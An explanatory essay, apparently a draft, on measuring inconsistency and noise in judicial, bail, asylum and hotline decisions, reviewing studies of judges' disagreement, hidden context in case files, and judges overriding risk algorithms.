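Take judges who grant 20% and 35% of 100 cases. If the stricter judge's 20 grants are all among the other's 35, they disagree on 15 cases. If none of the grants coincide, they disagree on 20 + 35 = 55. The inconsistency rate is therefore somewhere between 15% and 55%. (The draft gives 45% as the upper figure, but that is the share of cases which both judges would refuse. The draft's own formula gives 55%.)

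Fischman tested this on two justices of the US Supreme Court, who vote on the same cases, so we know how often they actually disagreed. In the 2000 to 2009 terms, Clarence Thomas voted in the liberal direction 29% of the time and Ruth Bader Ginsburg 62%. These rates alone are consistent with disagreement in anywhere from 33% to 91% of cases. The justices actually disagreed in 41%. Ginsburg took the liberal side and Thomas the conservative one in 37% of cases, and the reverse happened in 4%.

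For a larger group, the inconsistency rate is the average over all pairs of judges. Fischman imagines a court of seven judges who grant 10%, 20%, 25%, 30%, 35%, 50% and 60% of cases. Two of these judges chosen at random would disagree, on average, on between 21% and 50.5% of cases.

The truth need not lie at the bottom of the range, though it nearly did for Thomas and Ginsburg. It would lie exactly there if all judges ranked the cases in the same order, from strongest to weakest, and differed only in where they drew the line. Economists call this assumption *monotonicity* and often rely on it in studies of judges. But *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (Kolesár, Montiel Olea and Roth, 2025) reports that statistical tests frequently reject it, as does evidence from panels of judges who rule on the same case. The 4% of cases in which Thomas was the more liberal of the two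 also violate it.

Fischman gives a reason why disagreement could even be near the top of the range. Parties to a lawsuit tend to settle when the result is obvious, so the cases that reach a judge may be the ones that are hard to decide. Judges might disagree about how to rank these cases even if they would agree about how to rank all disputes.

Auerbach and Sobel propose a weaker assumption, which seems more believable. Judges may give an unrecorded fact different weight, but a fact that makes one judge more likely to grant a case never makes another less likely to. They also assume that the judges decide separately. The judges should then agree at least as often as they would if their decisions were unrelated. For the judges with rates of 20% and 35%, this lowers the maximum disagreement rate from 55% to 0.2 × 0.65 + 0.8 × 0.35 = 41%. The same calculation for Thomas and Ginsburg gives a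 maximum of 55%, which is still above the true figure. The assumption could fail if, for example, one judge sees a defendant's drug addiction as a reason for mercy and another sees it as a sign that the defendant will offend again.

Otherwise, narrowing the range requires data on several people deciding the same case. Kolesár and colleagues needed such data to study a quota that would make the stricter 90% of New York bail judges release as many defendants as the most lenient 10% do. The bail records alone put no limit on how many of the newly released defendants would misbehave, since the stricter judges might release people whom no judge had released before. The researchers got an informative estimate only after using a disagreement rate from panels of judges in São Paulo. This adds another assumption, though a more concrete one, that judges in New York disagree as often as judges in Brazil.

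### Discretion or error

Even an exact inconsistency rate wouldn't show how many decisions were wrong. Fischman imagines a court with two judges who are perfectly consistent because they decide every case in the same wrong way. If a third judge joins and decides every case correctly, the court becomes less consistent but more accurate.

However, judges' grant rates limit how far discretion can explain their differences. Suppose the law requires a grant in some cases, requires a refusal in others, and leaves the rest open. The share left open is the law's *indeterminacy*. A judge who makes no errors grants every case where the law requires it, none where the law requires a refusal, and any number of the open ones. If the law requires grants in 20% of cases and leaves another 20% open, that judge's grant rate is between 20% and 40%. A judge who grants 10% has wrongly refused at least 10% of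 all cases, and one who grants 60% has wrongly granted at least 20%.

Nobody knows the share of required grants, so Fischman tries every possible value and keeps the one that gives the lowest average error. Repeating this for every level of indeterminacy produces a curve. The possible combinations of indeterminacy and error are those on or above the curve.

For the seven imaginary judges, the curve starts at a minimum error rate of 12.9%, where every case has one right answer. The rate is that low only if the middle judge, who grants 30%, is right every time. With 20% of cases open, the minimum falls to 5.7%. It reaches zero once half of the cases are open, because the strictest and most lenient judges' grant rates are 50 percentage points apart and both judges have to be within the law for there to be no errors.

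The curve shows how often the judges must be wrong if the law always has an answer, and how many cases the law must leave open if the judges are always right. It can't show which of these assumptions is correct, but if the judges' rates are far enough apart, it rules out the view that the law is nearly always clear and the judges nearly always follow it.

### Asylum judges

Fischman applied these methods to asylum decisions, where the differences are notoriously large. To get asylum in the United States, an applicant must have suffered persecution, or have a well-founded fear of it, because of race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership in a particular social group.

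The data cover 2,593 cases that the New York Immigration Court decided in 2003. All of the applicants were from China and had applied on their own initiative, not in response to deportation proceedings, which makes it more likely that the judges had comparable caseloads. Fischman counted abandoned and withdrawn claims as refusals because people gave up more often when they had a strict judge. Dropping those claims would have made strict judges look less strict.

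Among judges with at least 50 cases, one granted 2% and another 89%. The others were spread fairly evenly between them, so the gap wasn't due to a couple of outliers. It is also far too large to be luck, since chance would typically move a judge's rate by about seven percentage points with 50 random cases.

By Fischman's point estimates, two randomly chosen judges would disagree on between 28.8% and 51.7% of the cases. If every case had one right answer, at least 20% of the decisions were wrong. If the law left 20% of cases open, at least 10% were wrong. For no judge to have made an error, at least 84% of cases would have to be open. (The raw gap between the extreme judges is 87 points. Fischman adjusts the estimates for chance variation, which probably explains the difference.)

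The claim that these judges were all just using their discretion is therefore a strong one, because it would mean that in at least five cases out of six, the law allowed the judge to decide either way. "Error" has a broad meaning here, though, and includes factual mistakes such as disbelieving a truthful applicant. Fischman suggests that some judges may read "well-founded fear" more generously than others, and that some are more inclined to believe applicants.

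Judges' impressions may be a poor guide to which point on the curve is right. *Jackpot Justice* (Copus and Hübert, 2023) compared appeals in two federal courts and found that inconsistency in the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, was about three times the level judges often claim is standard.

Auerbach and Sobel think researchers have exaggerated how much immigration judges disagree. They object that earlier studies treated gaps between judges' grant rates as if they measured disagreement and drew attention to the most extreme pairs of judges. Their analysis covers applications from May 2007 to September 2014 in the 16 busiest courts, with 92,218 cases for which another judge was available. They found limited differences between judges and substantial potential agreement.

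Their criticism of extreme pairs applies to Fischman's 84%, which depends almost entirely on the strictest and most lenient judges, but not to the 28.8%, which is an average over all pairs, calculated on the assumption that judges agree as much as their grant rates allow. Fischman did select cases by decision date rather than application date, which Auerbach and Sobel warn can mix difficult old cases with quick new ones. It is hard to see how this could produce rates of 2% and 89% for one nationality in one court in one year.

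Part of the agreement that Auerbach and Sobel found may come from how they counted. Only 29.6% of the applications ended in a grant and 10.3% in a denial, and they classed everything else, such as withdrawn applications, as "not granted" along with the denials. Many of those other cases might have ended the same way under any judge. Two judges who each granted a random 29.6% of cases would still agree 58% of the time. This way of counting is defensible, for the same reason that Fischman used it, but it means that a high rate of agreement is weaker evidence about the cases that judges actually had to decide.

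Both results could be right, since they describe different years and very different ranges of cases. Large gaps between judges remain. TRAC (2024), a research organisation that publishes immigration court data, reported that judges' denial rates in San Francisco ranged from 1.3% to 91.6% over the six years to September 2024. In New York, the gap between the highest and lowest rates was 89 percentage points. These are raw rates, so some of the difference may come from judges hearing different kinds of cases.

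### Leniency and consistency

Fischman's lower limit on disagreement is zero for two judges with the same grant rate, however much they disagree. In *Judicial Errors*, Norris (2017) found a way to measure that disagreement in courts where two judges consider a case one after the other.

Norris studied the Federal Court of Canada, which reviews the claims of people the government has denied refugee status. One judge reads the claim and decides whether there is an arguable case. If there is, a second judge holds a full hearing, and otherwise the claim ends. The court assigns the judges in both rounds more or less at random.

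In Norris's model, each claim has a strength, which judges see with some error. A judge's *leniency* is how weak a claim can look and still be approved. A judge's *consistency* is how small the judge's errors are. Approval rates alone can't separate the two, because a judge who approves the strongest fifth of claims and one who approves a fifth at random both approve 20%.

A second round of decisions can show whether one judge picked stronger claims than another. In an invented example, Judge Ames and Judge Boyd each approve 20 of 100 randomly assigned claims. Second-round judges then approve 12 of Ames's 20 but only 6 of Boyd's. Since Ames and Boyd started with similar claims and approved the same number, Ames must have been better at picking strong ones. This works even if the second-round judges make mistakes, as long as they approve strong claims more often than weak ones.

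No third round checks the second, so Norris compares how second-round judges decide claims that different first-round judges approved. Claims approved by a strict first judge are stronger on average than those approved by a lenient one. A consistent second judge therefore approves a much larger share of the strict judge's claims than of the lenient judge's, while an inconsistent second judge's approval rate differs less between the two.

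Norris estimates that judges who approved the same share of claims still disagreed on 13.2% of them. The disagreement is much larger as a share of approvals, because the court rejects most claims and both judges reject the hopeless ones. An equally strict colleague would have rejected 57.6% of the claims that an average judge approved. Norris also estimates that about 11,400 cases would have succeeded between 1995 and 2012 if everyone had received a full hearing, compared with about 3,700 that did succeed.

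These numbers depend on the assumption that a single scale of strength fits every claim and that judges in both rounds look for much the same thing. A first-round judge with an unusual but steady view of refugee law would often approve claims that later judges reject. That judge would look inconsistent in Norris's model, even if they would decide the same claim the same way every time. Norris's measure therefore probably includes stable pattern noise and occasion noise, and perhaps some legitimate differences of opinion.

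Norris thinks most of the inconsistency comes from errors in assessing claims rather than differences in ideology, and some evidence supports this. In their first five years, judges were less consistent when they had a heavy workload, and a judge's ideology is unlikely to change with workload. Workload made no difference to experienced judges. Judges also became much more consistent during their first year and kept improving for at least ten years. This improvement is more ambiguous evidence, since new judges may be learning to assess claims correctly or simply learning what their colleagues tend to approve. Lawyers' opinions of the judges, which Norris collected in a survey, also matched the estimates fairly well.

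## How often does information missing from the record explain the difference?

The court data behind these estimates contain little more than the outcome and the judge's name. Courts usually also keep a fuller file, sometimes with reasons, which an analyst puzzled by a decision can read. Manchanda and colleagues did this for 100 of the bail decisions in their study of Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. Behind every one they found a clerical error or a fact that their data lacked. This is weaker evidence than it seems that hidden context explains most odd decisions, and there is still no good general figure for how often hidden context is responsible.

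### Finding the decisions that don't fit

At these hearings, a magistrate chooses between two kinds of bond. A defendant with a personal bond promises to come back to court and pays nothing up front, while one with a secured bond must put up money before leaving jail. Most people arrested for misdemeanours (less serious crimes) in Harris County go home without a hearing. Magistrates see the rest, including people accused of domestic violence, repeat drunk driving or a new offence while awaiting trial.

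Manchanda and colleagues started with 531,921 cases from January 2020 to January 2025. They kept only cases with a full hearing and complete data, and only the first hearing in each. That left 22,361 decisions by 21 magistrates, who granted a personal bond in 17.5% of them.

For each magistrate, the researchers looked for decision trees that predict the bond from recorded facts such as the charge, the defendant's age and any earlier crimes. Quite different trees can be about equally accurate, though the usual approach is to keep only the best one. One good tree for Judge 17 (the magistrates are anonymous) used the defendant's age, while another used medical conditions instead of age. A decision that looks odd under one tree may make sense under the other.

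So they used an algorithm that finds every good tree. It turns the facts into yes-or-no questions and considers trees up to five questions deep. It scores each tree on its errors, with a small penalty for complexity, and keeps every tree that scores within 1% of the best. This collection is called a *Rashomon set*, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. The sets ranged from 7 trees for one magistrate to 1,188 for another.

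Manchanda and colleagues call a decision *unexplainable* if every tree in the magistrate's set predicts it incorrectly. About 18% of all decisions were unexplainable, and the share ranged from 2% to 33% across individual magistrates.

They then read 100 of these cases by hand. Some involved form errors. In one, the database showed a personal bond although the magistrate had argued against it in the comments, and someone had ticked more than one type of bond on the form. In other cases, the magistrate knew about events outside Harris County, which the county's data don't cover. One defendant said he had missed a court date because he was in custody elsewhere, and this influenced the magistrate to grant a personal bond. The remaining decisions depended on details that usually came up at the hearing.

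The clearest example is a pair of family assaults, both Class A misdemeanours with similar entries in the data. In one, a man threatened a woman during a dispute about seeing a baby and slammed a car door on her ankle, which left it swollen. In the other, a man punched his wife repeatedly, dragged her and hit a three-month-old child. The first man got a personal bond and the second did not. According to Manchanda and colleagues, the reason was the severity of the violence. Few people who had read both forms would call the cases alike, but the database has no field for severity, so they look alike in the data.

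The researchers also learned from the forms that magistrates sometimes grant a personal bond to someone with a pending felony charge, reasoning that the felony case will ensure punishment if the person offends again. So they added felony records to their data. The felony charge had been hidden context for anyone using only the misdemeanour data.

### Would ordinary files look any different?

The researchers read 100 of the roughly 4,000 unexplainable decisions, or about one in forty. If they chose those files at random and 3% of all the unexplainable decisions had no missing fact or error behind them, the chance of finding none of those in the sample would be 0.97 to the power of 100, or about 5%. The true share is therefore probably below 3%, and the number of files isn't the main problem.

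But the researchers read only the decisions that the trees got wrong. A bail file nearly always contains details that a database doesn't, so they would probably have found plenty of unrecorded details in 100 decisions that the trees got right too. Such details are evidence of why the trees failed only if they are more common in the decisions that the trees got wrong.

This objection is weaker for form errors. Two ticked boxes are presumably rare, and they directly explain why the database disagrees with the magistrate. A criminal charge in another county is also fairly specific. The details of the offence are the weakest category, because one can always find something in them. Manchanda and colleagues don't say how many of the 100 fell into each group.

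A written reason may also not be the real one. Magistrates in Harris County must give reasons when they order a secured bond in a misdemeanour case, but not when they grant a personal bond. A magistrate who ordered a secured bond on a whim would still have to write a reason on the form, and the obvious one to give would be the worst facts of the case.

A better test would mix misfits with ordinary cases, remove the decision and the magistrate's conclusions from each file, and ask readers to predict the bond. If the unrecorded details drove the misfit decisions, readers should correctly predict many that every tree got wrong. Giving the same files to a second magistrate would show how much disagreement remained when both magistrates had the same details.

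The 18% may overstate how often hidden context matters, because some misfits could be noise or could follow from recorded facts in a way too complicated for a small tree to capture. It may also understate it, because hidden context can influence decisions that the trees predict correctly. For example, a magistrate may order a secured bond partly because of hearing that an assault was brutal, but if the trees had already predicted that bond, the case doesn't count as a misfit.

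### What happens when the misfits are removed

Manchanda and colleagues write that all 100 cases were unexplainable "due to noise", by which they seem to mean anything that stops the data from fitting a model. But most of what they describe is hidden context, because two assaults of very different severity are not the same case. The form errors are mistakes in the record, and the magistrates may have decided those cases consistently.

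The choice of word matters mainly because the researchers then removed all the unexplainable cases, not just the 100 they had read, before measuring consistency. In the remaining cases, magistrates matched their own rulings 76% of the time and each other's about 55% of the time.

Suppose two magistrates decide a set of similar cases purely by chance, one granting 60% and the other 40%. If they decided the same cases again, each would match their own earlier decisions 52% of the time and the other's 48%. The best-fitting rule is "always grant" for the first magistrate and "always refuse" for the second. If an analyst throws out every decision that breaks these rules, only grants remain for the first and only refusals for the second. Each then appears perfectly consistent, and they appear to disagree about everything.

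The real magistrates weren't deciding at random, but the filter had a large effect on the results for some of them. Before filtering, the best tree for Judge 4 matched 66% of that magistrate's decisions. Afterwards, a tree with settings that allowed slightly more complexity matched 92% of the remaining decisions. The finding that a small tree reproduces at least 85% of the decisions for 17 of the 21 magistrates also excludes the decisions that the filter removed as misfits.

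If the misfits were due to missing facts, removing the misfits is a sensible way to see how magistrates treat the facts on record. If many were due to noise, removing them hid the inconsistency the study was trying to measure. So the case for the 76% depends on the 100 files, which can't settle whether missing facts or noise caused the misfits.

The 55% is also hard to interpret because of how often magistrates reached the same outcome. Manchanda and colleagues describe it as close to random guessing, but magistrates refused a personal bond in 82.5% of cases, and removing the misfits left the balance of outcomes fairly similar. Two magistrates who each refused a random 82.5% would agree 71% of the time, so 76% is only slightly better than chance and 55% is worse. A figure that low could come from magistrates with conflicting rules, or from the sampling, which took about the same number of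 comparisons from every pair of magistrates, however few cases they had decided.

The magistrates didn't get quite the same mix of cases, either. A model given only the facts of a case correctly predicted which magistrate had decided it 12.7% of the time, compared with 4.8% by chance. Their cases differed little on most facts but more on some that could matter, such as immigration holds and whether the defendant was poor. Some of the gap between magistrates may therefore come from differences in their cases, which properly random assignment would avoid.

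### Rules that changed

Changes in the rules can make consistent people look inconsistent. Before 2019, Harris County's magistrates mostly followed a fixed schedule, under which bail for a misdemeanour started at $500 and rose in $500 steps with the charges and the defendant's criminal history. A court settlement then gave magistrates real discretion, and required "clear and convincing" evidence of a risk before they could order a secured bond in a misdemeanour case. A magistrate who followed the rules in both 2018 and 2020 could have treated two identical defendants differently.

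Manchanda and colleagues avoided this problem by starting in 2020, but a magistrate whose practice shifted over the next five years could still look inconsistent when the study compared similar cases from different years. Auerbach and Sobel's method reduces this risk by comparing immigration judges scheduled on the same day.

Changes like this are known as *decision drift*. *An End-to-End Approach for Online Decision Mining and Decision Drift Analysis* (Scheibel and Rinderle-Ma, 2023) gives the example of a bank that runs an extensive check on any loan application above 80,000 and later lowers the limit to 50,000. An application for 60,000 gets a normal check before the change and an extensive one after it. If a log holds 50 such applications from each period, an analyst who ignores the dates will find a 50–50 split and might conclude that staff were deciding at random. Sorting the applications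 by date would reveal the change.

A new rule is harder to spot as it arrives. Scheibel and Rinderle-Ma's software learns a rule from recent cases, then checks for warning signs such as a drop in the rule's accuracy, a change in how often staff choose each action, and new or shifting data. When it detects a change, it relearns the rule from recent cases. In a simulation of the bank with 5,000 applications, the limit changed after the first 2,500, and the software detected the change 505 applications later. A large bank might handle that many in a day, but an office with ten such cases a week would take almost a year.

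The software also seems to raise false alarms. It learned new rules 19 times on a real log of loan offers, although Scheibel and Rinderle-Ma think the log probably contained no drift. They attribute the repeated changes to insufficient data. An unrecorded fact that becomes more common over time could presumably trigger the same alarm even if the rules stayed the same.

### Faces

Some influences on a decision would never appear on a form. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) studied which defendants judges jail before trial in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, using 51,751 arrests and a police photograph from each. They trained one model to predict the judge's decision from the charge, criminal record, age and gender, and another to predict it from the photograph alone.

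They tested how often a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen defendant who was jailed than to a randomly chosen one who was released. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The two models together were right 78% of the time, and the photograph alone gave 62.5%, or about 45% of the improvement over guessing. By another common measure, the share of variation explained, the photograph accounted for about 27% of what the two models could predict.

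Judges jailed defendants in the top quarter of face scores 20.4 percentage points more often than those in the bottom quarter. The gap between people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes was only 4.8 points.

Demographic features and first impressions, such as how trustworthy or attractive someone looks, explained only 22% of the variation in the photograph model's predictions. To find out what else it had picked up, Ludwig and Mullainathan altered artificial faces to raise or lower the predicted chance of jail and asked people to describe the differences. The two features that stood out were a well-groomed look and a fuller, heavier face, and judges were more likely to release defendants with either. Staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society had not recognised these patterns.

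By law, the decision to jail a defendant before trial is supposed to depend on the risk that the defendant will flee or be rearrested, so a judge could defend using appearance if it were a good guide to that risk. Ludwig and Mullainathan calculated how strongly a defendant's face would have to predict rearrest to justify the weight judges appear to give it. Among released defendants, the link was about half that strong. Nobody can observe whether the jailed defendants would have been rearrested, but the link among them would have to be nearly five times as strong as among the released to make up the difference. Ludwig and Mullainathan tentatively conclude that judges are making a mistake.

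The judges may have been responding to something that goes with appearance, such as a defendant's manner in court, rather than to faces themselves. Ludwig and Mullainathan also ran an experiment in which ordinary people made imaginary bail decisions using randomly altered photographs. The participants were more likely to jail defendants who looked less well groomed or had thinner faces. This makes it more plausible that appearance itself affects judges, though judges have training and experience that the participants lacked.

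If appearance does affect judges, it is hidden context for anyone working from the usual court data. It would also be an improper influence, so a decision can have a hidden cause without having a good reason. A researcher reading the Harris County files would be unlikely to find such a cause, because a magistrate wouldn't write that a defendant looked scruffy and might not even know that it had mattered. Ludwig and Mullainathan cite psychological research showing that people typically can't explain why they notice the things they do.

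Together, the record and the photograph explained only 11% of the variation in judges' decisions. Legitimate hidden context probably explains some of the rest, since judges also have the police account of the arrest and may hear from lawyers and family members. But differences between judges, noise and the limits of the models would also leave variation unexplained, and the study can't separate how much each contributes.

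### When the record is probably enough

Staff at the child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which calls a social worker should investigate. Researchers who study these decisions have over 800 facts about the families, including past contact with the county's prison and welfare systems, but they don't know what the caller said. Two families could match on all of these facts even though one caller had seen a child with bruises and the other had only heard shouting. Medical records have similar gaps. A patient may tell the doctor that she would rather avoid surgery, and the doctor may act on this without writing it down.

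*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) presents a way to find decisions that such gaps probably didn't affect much. The researchers train a model to predict the hotline workers' decisions from the recorded facts, then pick out the cases where it gives one decision at least a 95% chance. They also check that the model is *calibrated*, meaning that workers make the predicted decision in about 95% of the cases where the model gives it a 95% chance.

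If unrecorded facts often changed the workers' decisions in these cases, those decisions would vary more than they do. When 95% of similar cases end the same way, unrecorded facts could have reversed the usual decision in at most 5% of them. The same limit applies to noise and to differences between workers.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) used the first call about each of 47,305 children. Its model could confidently predict many decisions to investigate but few decisions not to. Apparently, a family's history is sometimes enough to trigger an investigation but rarely enough to rule one out. The content of the call probably matters a lot when workers decide not to investigate, though disagreement between workers could produce the same pattern.

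De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that a model's poor predictions don't show that the workers were inconsistent, because it may be the wrong kind of model. For the same reason, poor predictions don't show that information was missing from the record.

A model's high confidence can also mislead if one person handled most of the similar cases. Suppose one worker takes all the night calls and investigates every one about a certain type of family. The model will predict these decisions confidently, but it has learned one worker's habit. De-Arteaga and colleagues estimate how much each prediction would change if one worker's decisions counted for slightly more, and set aside predictions that depend heavily on one or a few people. This check can't detect a prejudice that all the workers share, because it would make their decisions just as predictable as good judgment would.

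When a model can confidently predict a decision, this shows only that unrecorded facts rarely changed the result among the cases in the data. The decision may still depend on those facts, so the claim that it does not goes a little too far. If all 100 late customers in the invented shop had phoned, the clerks would have granted all 100 requests. A model would predict this perfectly without data on phone calls, but it would be wrong about the next late customer who hadn't called.

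## Did the unrecorded information make the decisions better?

Information missing from the record may explain a decision without justifying it, as defendants' faces seem to have done in Mecklenburg County. An analyst therefore has to find out whether people used such information and whether it improved their decisions. Reading files, as researchers did in Harris County, can help answer the first question. Answering the second also requires knowing how the cases turned out.

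### The broken leg

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl gave the best-known argument for letting people overrule a formula. Suppose a sociologist has an equation that uses facts such as age and academic subject to predict whether a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and it gives a probability of 90%. If the family doctor then mentions that the professor has just broken a leg, a sensible sociologist would abandon the equation's prediction. Broken legs are too rare to have shaped the equation, but anyone can see that one makes the trip unlikely.

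The example works because the new fact is certain and its effect is obvious, which isn't true of most overrides. A judge may sense that a defendant is sincere without knowing how often defendants who seem sincere turn up for trial. In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Dawes, Faust and Meehl reviewed the research and concluded that clinicians who were free to depart from a formula found too many exceptions and made more bad corrections than good ones.

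### Outcomes that only some decisions reveal

It is hard to check whether unrecorded information improved real decisions. A bail judge wants to know whether a defendant would miss court or commit a crime if released, but the data show this only for defendants who were released. Researchers call such outcomes, observed only for cases decided one way, *selective labels*. A bank has the same problem with the loans it refused. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) says the core difficulty is that the data for evaluating a new system come from the decision process it is meant to improve.

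We can use released defendants to estimate how jailed defendants with the same record would have behaved only if we assume that hidden context doesn't matter. If a judge jailed a man who made threats in the courtroom and released another who looked the same on paper, the second man's behavior is weak evidence of how the first would have behaved.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, got around part of the problem by using the differences between lenient and strict judges. In an invented example, Judge Ortiz and Judge Pell are each randomly assigned 100 defendants. Ortiz releases 90, and 18 of them miss court. Pell releases 80, and 14 of them miss court. An analyst ranks Ortiz's 90 released defendants with an algorithm that predicts risk from the recorded facts, then counts the ten riskiest as jailed. Suppose seven of those ten missed court.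 Only 11 of the remaining 80 did, compared with 14 of Pell's 80. The analyst doesn't have to guess any outcomes, because Ortiz released all 90 defendants.

The analyst can use this method to make a lenient judge stricter, but not to release anyone Ortiz jailed. The comparison also gives the algorithm some help. Ortiz had already jailed ten defendants, perhaps using information the algorithm lacks, so the result that beats Pell's comes from Ortiz and the algorithm together.

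Kleinberg and colleagues used data on 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013, and sorted the judges into fifths by leniency. Judges in the second most lenient fifth jailed an extra 6.6% of defendants compared with the most lenient fifth, and had 9.9% less "crime", which here mostly means missing court because New York law required judges to consider only that risk. The algorithm could have achieved the same reduction by jailing only an extra 2.8%, starting with the riskiest defendants whom the most lenient judges had released. If it had jailed the full 6.6%, crime would have fallen by 20.1%.

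The paper's headline estimates are larger but need stronger assumptions. If the algorithm had re-ranked all defendants, it could have cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. Those estimates require guesses about what jailed defendants would have done if released, so hidden context could distort them in a way it can't distort the comparison between Ortiz and Pell.

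### Perhaps the judges had other aims, or saw more

A judge who releases a risky defendant isn't necessarily mistaken. The judge may care more about violent crime than missed court dates, or want to avoid jailing more people from one racial group. Kleinberg and colleagues found that the algorithm's rule could reduce every category of crime they measured, including violent crime, while also reducing racial disparities. So neither of those aims explains the judges' results. An aim that the data don't record, such as keeping a parent at home with a child, could still explain some of them.

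Judges also have information that the algorithm doesn't. If they had used it to pick out the low-risk defendants among those who looked risky on paper, the people they released should have appeared in court fairly reliably. Judges released 48.5% of the 1% of defendants whom the algorithm ranked as riskiest, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear, compared with about 15% of released defendants in general.

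Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a second model to predict the judges' decisions from the recorded facts. They then compared the judges with a "predicted judge", a rule that releases the defendants whom the model rates most likely to be released. This rule reflects the judges' usual habits, including the bad ones, but not their moods or what they saw of the defendant. It still did better than the real judges, so whatever made them depart from their usual practice did more harm than good. Kleinberg and colleagues attribute this to inconsistency, which could come from a judge's mood or from giving too much weight to striking details such as the defendant's appearance.

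Even if the extra information did not improve decisions on balance, the judges may have recognized many real exceptions and lost the benefit by treating a larger number of ordinary cases as exceptions. An average over all judges could also hide a few who used the information well.

*Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) takes another approach to these objections. It derives a test that can allow for both a judge's private information and the judge's own view of how bad each mistake is. Suppose a judge releases young defendants, 40% of whom miss court, and jails older defendants facing the same charge, at most 25% of whom would have missed it. (More lenient judges' cases can provide that upper limit.) A judge whose beliefs were accurate on average, and who wanted to jail the defendants most likely to miss court, would not do this. Such a judge would see everyone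 jailed as at least as risky as everyone released, however good the private information was and wherever the judge drew the line, so the jailed group's true rate could not be lower than the released group's.

The argument fails if the judge thinks age matters in itself, for example because jail is harder on young people. Someone has to decide in advance which facts may affect the judge's aims and which may only affect the prediction. According to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, Rambachan's results imply that at least 32% of the judges studied might benefit from using machine learning in bail decisions. The article also notes that the research measures only one narrow outcome, while even a short stay in jail can make an innocent person lose a job, a home or access to medication.

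### Overriding an algorithm

In many courts the judge now sees an algorithm's recommendation before deciding, and can override it. This makes it easier to see where the judge's own opinion made a difference. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) found that 90% of judges in one large mid-Atlantic city did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. The details that follow come from the 2023 working paper, which has the same headline results.

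The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The algorithm gave each defendant a risk score and recommended release or jail. Judges overrode it in 18% of cases. They jailed 12% of the people it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended jailing.

A judge may override the algorithm simply because they prefer to release more people, which doesn't show whether the judge is skilled. So Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 85% of defendants, they asked how many of the 85% with the lowest risk scores would have missed court or been rearrested, either of which they counted as misconduct.

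Judges had jailed some of those low-scoring defendants, so the researchers had to estimate how these defendants would have behaved if released. They could learn from other judges' decisions because the court assigned cases more or less at random within each shift. For each risk-score cut-off, they plotted every judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released. They fitted a straight line and extended it to a release rate of 100%, where everyone's behaviour would be observed. The line usually didn't have to go far beyond the data, because many judges released nearly everyone with a low score.

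This method relies mainly on random assignment. Without using it, the researchers could only have concluded that somewhere between 0% and 98% of the judges did worse than the algorithm.

By their estimate, the judges' decisions raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points compared with the algorithm, or about 15%. Around 69% of the judges did worse than if they had chosen whom to release at random, though the standard error on this figure is 14 points. Of the people the judges released, 15.9% went on to miss court or be rearrested, while the estimate for all defendants, including those in jail, is 14.7%. So the judges seem to have jailed people who were on average safer than the people they released. (Releasing everyone would lower the rate of misconduct per released person, but not the total amount, because there would be more people to commit it.)

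The researchers checked whether the judges had other aims that might explain this. The results were similar when they counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only new arrests for violent crimes, and when they weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society. The judges who beat the algorithm on accuracy also tended to be fairer by race, so the others were probably not giving up accuracy for fairness.

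### What the better judges did differently

The data are too noisy to say for certain which judges belong to the 10%, so Angelova and colleagues compared two groups instead. They put judges who were at least 90% likely to be worse than the algorithm in a "low-skill" group and the rest in a "high-skill" group, which may well include some who are also worse than the algorithm. But the differences between judges weren't just luck, since a judge's performance in the first half of the period predicted performance in the second half fairly well.

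The two groups used the recorded facts in much the same way. They overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants with similar scores. Experience, political affiliation and having a law degree didn't predict which group a judge was in. Judges who had been police officers were less likely to be in the high-skill group, though the researchers had no clear explanation.

They then built a predicted judge for each group, much as Kleinberg and colleagues had done for New York. The two predicted judges performed almost identically. The real high-skill judges did better than their predicted version, and the real low-skill judges did worse than theirs. It seems that both groups departed from their usual practice because of things outside the algorithm's data, but that only the high-skill judges made better decisions as a result.

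Some of the low-skill judges' mistakes can be seen in how they used the report on each defendant, which included details that the algorithm didn't use. They were less willing than the other judges to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, though neither predicted misconduct particularly well. They also gave less weight to warnings from court staff, such as that a defendant might be a danger to others, even though these warnings did predict misconduct.

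Low-skill judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After they handled the case of a defendant arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. High-skill judges' release rates hardly changed. For judges as a whole, the extra caution brought no detectable fall in misconduct among the people they released, and it wore off by the fourth shift. This is occasion noise with a known cause that would not appear in the later defendants' files.

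It is less clear what the high-skill judges knew. In a survey of 28 judges, the high-skill ones reported giving more weight to mental health, substance abuse and defendants' finances, and less to race, which fits the idea that they noticed something useful. But in the court data, defendant misconduct was 1.5 percentage points lower under these judges than under the algorithm, and the way they typically used the facts in the reports explains very little of the difference. This is odd, because judges in this city generally decided from the report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes. They may have combined the facts in ways the researchers' model missed, or relied on details the researchers hadn't coded.

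Better information may explain only part of the high-skill judges' better results. They imposed drug and alcohol conditions 9.3 percentage points more often than low-skill judges, and pretrial supervision 12.8 points more often. If treatment or supervision prevents misconduct, some of their defendants did well because of that help rather than because the judge was better at predicting who was safe.

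### Swapping the doctors' decisions

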